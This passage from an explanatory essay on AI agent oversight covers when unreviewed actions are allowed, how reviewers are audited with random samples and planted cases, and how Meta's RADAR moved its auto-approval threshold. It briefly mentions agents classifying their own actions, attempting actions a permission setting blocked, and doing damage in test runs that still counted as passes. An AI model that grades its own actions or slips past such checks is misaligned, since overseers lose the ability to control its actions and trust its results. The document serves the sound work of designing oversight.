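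In this case the regulator, not BP, classified BP's plan, relying partly on earlier environmental studies of the region and of the sale of drilling leases. But those studies covered large areas, and the exclusion dated from before drilling at such depths was common. The exclusion had exceptions for relatively untested deep water and for new or unusual technology, but someone had to decide whether they applied, and by 2009 companies had drilled many deepwater wells without a disaster.

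In its plan, BP called a spill unlikely but estimated that an uncontrolled blowout could release 162,000 barrels a day, more than twice the rate at which oil later escaped. BP also said it could respond to a spill of that size. A detailed environmental review might have tested that claim and led to better equipment for capping a deep well.

Such a review would probably not have prevented the blowout. The presidential commission on the disaster traced it to failed cement at the bottom of the well, a pressure test that the crew misread, and management failures at BP and its contractors. An environmental study completed a year earlier would not have covered the cement job. BP also changed its procedure for temporarily sealing the well several times in the final week, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had formally assessed the risk of those changes. The regulator approved a version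 of the procedure as a drilling matter, without reopening the environmental question.

In August 2010, the Interior Department restricted the use of the exclusion for deepwater drilling and required environmental assessments while it reviewed its rules. This was a reasonable response to the risk of another large spill, but it did little to address bad cement. A deployer should match the review to the fault it is supposed to catch. For example, a lawyer who reviews an agent's privacy notice won't find a bug in the agent's refund calculations.

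### Who should classify an agent's changes

A deployer also has to classify changes, such as giving an agent a new tool, a higher limit or a new underlying model. Suppose the retailer's refund agent can pay up to $60 without asking, and the team that runs it wants to raise the limit to $250. The team will get fewer interruptions if the change counts as minor, while the finance department will absorb the losses from any errors. Someone outside the team should therefore decide whether the change is minor. The same conflict of interest is a reason to use a separate automated reviewer instead of letting an agent classify its own actions.

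A separate job title isn't enough to make reviewers independent, because the engineers in Boeing's certification unit still worked for the company that wanted the approval. The person who classifies the refund agent's changes shouldn't report to the manager who wants them, and needs enough time to examine them. That person also needs evidence the team hasn't interpreted. The NRC's inspectors read Edison's evaluation and missed a fault in the underlying calculations. A reviewer at the retailer could run the changed agent on 500 past refunds in a sandbox and compare the results with what staff decided, instead of relying on the team's summary.

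A small company may have nobody outside the team to judge whether a change is minor. It can instead use a fixed rule that giving an agent a higher spending limit or a new ability to alter data requires a full review. The Gulf of Mexico exclusion remained in use as drilling moved into deeper water, so the company should also give each rule an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it.

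### Recording what a classification depends on

A classification applies to one version of a system under particular conditions. The retailer could record that it considers unreviewed refunds low-risk because they are at most $60, each order can have only one refund, and staff can cancel a payment within a day. If any of these facts changes, the classification should lapse until someone renews it.

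The new classification may be the same as the old one. Raising the limit from $60 to $250 is about the same proportional increase as Boeing made to MCAS. Under the cost rule, though, a $2 review is still not worthwhile for a typical refund below $250. Switching to instant payments could matter more, even if the limit stays at $60, because staff could no longer cancel a mistaken refund.

Whoever renews the classification should test its assumptions under the conditions in which the failure would occur. If the retailer relies on staff to notice wrong refunds, it could insert some into the queue on a busy day, when staff are also dealing with other alerts. Testing with one wrong refund on a quiet afternoon would repeat the weakness of Boeing's simulator evaluations. The retailer should also test whether the changed agent works before deciding who must approve it, because a change can be classified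 correctly and still be unsafe.

We can't tell from these cases how often companies misclassify their own changes, because investigators examined them only after something had gone wrong. The NRC's staff reviewed major replacements at other nuclear plants and decided to keep 10 CFR 50.59 as it was. The 737 MAX review team noted that most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, and that delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if oversight is adequate. A deployer can estimate its own error rate by having an outsider reclassify a random sample of the changes its teams called minor. If 5% of those classifications are wrong, a sample of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one error.

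## Checking the threshold and moving it

When an agent acts below its threshold, the deployer learns of a mistake only if someone notices the result. A customer will complain about a refund that is too small but may say nothing about one that is too large. The deployer therefore has to look for errors among the actions nobody reviewed. It also has to test how well its reviewers handle the actions they see.

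### Sampling unreviewed actions

A deployer can pick unreviewed actions at random and have someone examine each one afterwards. The choice has to be random, because actions that drew complaints aren't typical of the rest.

Even a random sample can include too few actions from an important group to estimate that group's error rate well. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 unreviewed actions a day, of which 95,000 stay inside the company and 5,000 affect outsiders. A random sample of 1,000 will include only about 50 external actions. If the deployer instead samples 500 from each group, it can estimate the external error rate much more precisely. It can still calculate the overall error rate by weighting the internal rate at 95% and the external rate at 5%.

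Software can do much of this checking. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) reports that an automated audit costs $0.0028 per action, so auditing all 100,000 would cost $280 a day. It suggests auditing actions with external effects as they happen, and lower-risk internal ones later or by sampling. In one example, an agent's routine transfer of a promotional e-mail was risky because the draft contained internal prices and was going to an outside marketing platform. The study replayed flagged actions in a sandbox to confirm that they broke a policy. This exposes false alarms but not violations that the audit missed, so people should also sample the actions it passed.

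### What a clean sample proves

The limit of 3/n used earlier for refunds comes from a short calculation. If a share p of an agent's actions is harmful, the chance that n independent samples are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death, and advises using it for samples above 30.

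If a deployer examines 3,000 independent actions and finds no harm, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions is below about 0.1%. At 100,000 actions a day, that still allows up to about 100 harmful ones a day. Lowering the upper limit to one a day would take about 300,000 samples with no harm found. If one of the 3,000 actions is harmful, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%, or 160 a day.

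Small tests prove very little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran agents repeatedly through business tasks. For tasks with no damage in eight runs, it gives an upper limit of 37% on the damage rate. On another task, the agent did damage in four of 32 runs, although all 32 counted as passes. A single run of that task would have had a seven-in-eight chance of showing no damage.

The sampled actions also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 actions come from only 30 sessions, and an agent that misunderstands its instructions gets the whole session wrong. The deployer then has closer to 30 observations than 3,000, and the limit is nearer 10% than 0.1%. The deployer should draw the sample from many sessions, users and days.

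The rule also assumes that examiners recognise every harmful action. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If they did no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, it would be about 0.7%. Examiners should do better than that, because they can see how each action turned out and no agent is waiting for an answer, but the deployer needs to check that they do.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against treating this pessimistic limit as an estimate. Suppose a new agent has made no errors in 300 actions and an old one has made 30 in 10,000. The new agent's upper limit is 1% and the old one's measured rate is 0.3%, but this doesn't show that the new agent is worse. Adding up the limits for 20 types of action also exaggerates the risk, because the true rates are unlikely to all be at their limits.

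### Planted test cases

Sampling measures how often the agent makes mistakes. A deployer can measure how often reviewers catch those mistakes by planting harmful requests among the real ones, as Apollo Research proposed for AI companies' most consequential approvals. The software must never carry out a planted action, even if the reviewer approves it.

The same method works on automated reviewers. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, used AI models to check its tasks for mistakes, and included deliberately planted defects as controls. If a reviewer finds no defects in 500 tasks but also misses most of the planted ones, its report is weak evidence that the tasks are sound.

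Planted cases should look like ordinary requests and be rare, so that reviewers don't start to expect them. They should also vary, because a reviewer who always stops a mass deletion may overlook a supplier's changed bank details. Testing is slow when planted cases are rare. If one request in 100 is planted and each reviewer answers 100 a day, one reviewer needs 200 working days to produce 200 results, and a team of ten needs 20.

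### Override rates and response times

IMDA recommends auditing human oversight with two indicators that most approval systems can record automatically. A low override rate, which means people seldom reject or modify an agent's actions, may be a sign of rubber-stamping. A short response time may be a sign of fatigue or too much trust in the agent.

A low override rate can also mean that the agent is good. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 requests and refuse ten, all of them harmful:

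| | Good agent, careful reviewers | Poor agent, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10 | 100 |
| Harmful requests refused | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 90 |
| Planted cases caught, out of 50 | 50 | 5 |

The override rate is the same, so only the planted cases show the difference. They also let the deployer estimate how many harmful requests the agent made. If reviewers refuse ten harmful requests and catch 10% of planted ones, the agent probably made about 100.

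Response times are ambiguous too. Two seconds may be enough for a familiar command, and ten minutes may mean that the reviewer stepped away. Changes over time are more informative, such as a drop in a reviewer's time on payment requests from 20 seconds in March to four in June. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. The outlier isn't necessarily the problem, because someone who refuses 8% of requests while colleagues refuse 1% may be the only one reading them.

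### Counting incidents

Some harms are too rare to show up reliably in any sample a deployer could practically review, so the deployer also needs a record of the incidents people happen to discover. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives a method for checking whether published incident reports contain the information needed to estimate how often agents go out of control. It counts attempts as well as completed actions. Deployers should log both too, because an attempt that a permission setting blocked may succeed after someone changes the setting.

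The log should also include the number of actions the agent took, so that the company can calculate an incident rate. If incidents rise from two in March to four in April while actions rise from two million to eight million, the rate has halved even though the count has doubled. The rate also depends on how hard people look for incidents, so a fall may only mean that staff have stopped reporting them.

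### How Meta moved its threshold

Meta has published results from moving a threshold on live work. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer. Over the previous year, changes per developer had risen by 51% and the code in each change had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI agents, and reviewers were falling behind. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to Meta's code.

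RADAR first excludes some kinds of code, such as open-source code. For most other changes, a machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score then predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident, a failure in Meta's live systems. RADAR ranks changes by this score, so a threshold at the 25th percentile admits the quarter ranked safest, and one at the 50th admits the safest half.

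A language model then reads the code. It can accept a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change falls into a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests. Changes written by software wait for a set time before they take effect, and a person can still reject them during that time.

The threshold depends on who or what wrote the change. For people, the default is the 5th percentile. AI tools without an established record get the 20th, and those with a good record get the 50th. Code transformations that follow fixed rules, with no language model involved, can skip the risk score because Meta has vetted the rules.

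Meta relaxed the threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues don't give the approval rate under the stricter threshold, so it isn't clear how much the move raised it. Developers reverted (undid) RADAR-approved changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-approved changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues conclude that the wider threshold did not make the code less safe.

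The published rates can't establish that, because they cover all 535,290 changes and don't separate those that only the wider threshold let in. Suppose Meta's other changes cause 250 incidents per 100,000 and RADAR's cause a fiftieth as many, or five. If half of RADAR's changes come from the safest quarter and cause one incident per 100,000, the other half would cause nine. The newly admitted changes would then cause incidents at nine times the rate of the old ones, while RADAR's overall rate would still be a fiftieth of the rate for Meta's other changes.

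### Why the comparison overstates safety

RADAR selects low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents whether or not a person reviews them. Suppose low-risk changes cause one incident per 100,000 with human review and two without it, while all other changes cause 100. The unreviewed changes would have a fiftieth of the others' incident rate, even though skipping review doubled their incidents. A deployer will make the same mistake if it judges the effect of skipping review by comparing its agent's unreviewed actions with its escalated ones.

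Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that other policies may have changed at the same time as the threshold. They also report that experts examined every incident and judged that a human reviewer could not have detected any of them. This finding is more relevant than the fiftieth because it concerns what review would have achieved, but it relies on the experts' judgment after the fact.

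A fairer test would send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers anyway and compare the two groups. If 1% of reviewed changes and 1.5% of unreviewed ones were later reverted, about 8,000 changes in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference in incidents at the rates in the example would take more than two million changes in each group. Reverts are therefore the more practical measure, although developers revert some changes only as a precaution and fix some faults without reverting anything.

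### When to loosen and when to tighten

The best evidence for moving a threshold comes from the actions closest to it. Suppose the retailer's refund agent must ask about any refund above $60, each review costs $2, and reviewers catch 80% of wrong refunds. To decide whether to raise the limit to $100, the retailer can look at refunds between $60 and $100, which staff already review. If 1% of them are wrong, reviewing an $80 refund prevents an average loss of 64 cents, so the retailer should raise the limit. To decide whether to lower it, the retailer can sample refunds just below $60. If 6% of those are wrong, reviewing a $50 refund prevents an average loss of $2.40, so the retailer should lower the limit.

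Meta loosens its rules for one source of changes at a time. An AI tool's instructions for a particular job, such as removing unused code, qualify for automatic approval only after 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts, few human rejections and a minimum number of completed changes. Meta can then raise the daily limit for those instructions, in some cases to 2,000 changes. If the instructions cause an incident, Meta can pause or permanently block them.

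The daily limit should rise gradually, because a clean record at low volume is weak evidence of safety at high volume. If a tool makes ten changes a day for 60 days without an incident, the upper limit on its incident rate is 0.5%. At 2,000 changes a day, that rate would mean ten incidents daily.

A deployer can also loosen a threshold for some users or systems first. According to IMDA, Singapore's Government Technology Agency initially gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to developers in other agencies, and contractors will follow.

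Tightening a threshold should require less evidence than loosening it, because a needlessly strict threshold wastes reviewers' time, while a loose one may allow irreversible harm. One serious incident can justify immediately requiring approval for that type of action while the deployer investigates. But too much tightening brings back approval fatigue, so the extra approvals should have an end date.

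The effect of a stricter threshold can't be fully predicted from old logs, because they don't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have stopped or tried something worse. *agent-risk* (2026) addresses this by saving the state of the sandbox before risky steps in 7,200 test runs, then restarting the agent from those points with the action refused. Its predicted harm rates were within 1.5 percentage points of those in live tests, and the restarts and existing log together required 15% as many agent calls.

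The same paper accepts a new approval rule only if it meets limits declared in advance. Tests must show, with 95% confidence for each limit, that the agent causes harm in at most 25% of runs and succeeds in at least 37%. Those limits suit a test environment and would be far too loose for live refunds, but any deployer can set its own limits in advance. Otherwise a team can keep sampling until it gets the result it wants. If 0.1% of an agent's actions are harmful and the team examines 1,000 each week, it has a 37% chance of finding no harmful actions in a given week and an 84% chance of having at least one such week in four.

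### Events that reset a threshold

A clean record, like the classification of a change, is no longer valid once the agent or its conditions change. IMDA recommends deciding in advance which events trigger a review, including model updates, changes to tools, new areas of use, declining performance and new legal requirements.

| Event | What may have changed | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
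| New model | How often the agent errs, and when it asks | Return to the stricter threshold and start the count of clean samples again |
| New tool | The agent can take actions it has no record of | Require approval for the tool's actions until they have a record |
| New data access | A familiar action, such as sending an e-mail, can leak more | Score again every action that can send data out |
| New kind of customer or task | Old samples no longer represent the work | Take a fresh sample before relying on the old error rate |

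A full reset after every model update can be expensive. Reviewing 3,000 refunds at $2 each costs $6,000, which the retailer may not want to spend every month. It can first run the sandbox test on the new model with past refunds, then shorten the period of extra review if the model does well. The test still won't show how the new model handles situations that don't appear in the past refunds.

IMDA would review minor changes, such as refinements to an agent's instructions, less heavily than model updates or changes in autonomy. This saves work, but a small edit can have a large effect. If someone adds "avoid bothering customers with unnecessary questions" to the refund agent's instructions, the agent may stop asking about suspicious claims. As with MCAS, a change should be classed as minor only after testing what it does.

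### Change plans for medical devices

The FDA faces a similar problem with medical devices that use AI, because manufacturers want to retrain them on new data and a significant change normally requires a new application. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2022, a manufacturer can instead get a predetermined change control plan approved, then make the changes in it without applying again. The device must already be safe and effective without those changes.

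The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into a description of the specific changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The August 2025 edition keeps these three parts. The protocol must state in advance which results are acceptable. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and so will most changes to the plan itself.

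The FDA also recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the last version and the original. Comparing it with the original guards against small declines that add up over successive versions. The nuclear rule allows such a build-up because it compares each change only with the plant as already modified.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version within subgroups of patients, where an overall average could have hidden a decline.

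Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers could not identify why so few did. One possible reason is that a company has to know what it will want to change before it sells the device.

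The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception. A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment of whether it meets the Act's requirements, but not if the provider defined the change in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

The retailer can write such a plan for its refund limit. At $2 a review and an 80% catch rate, reviewing a $100 refund is worthwhile only if more than 2.5% of such refunds are wrong. The plan could let the team raise the limit from $60 to $100 if a check of 1,000 refunds between those amounts puts the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate below 2.5%. If the check finds 15 wrong refunds, the bound is about 2.3% and the team can raise the limit. If it finds 20, the bound is about 2.9% and the limit stays at $60. Someone outside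 the team has to approve any change to the 2.5% cutoff.
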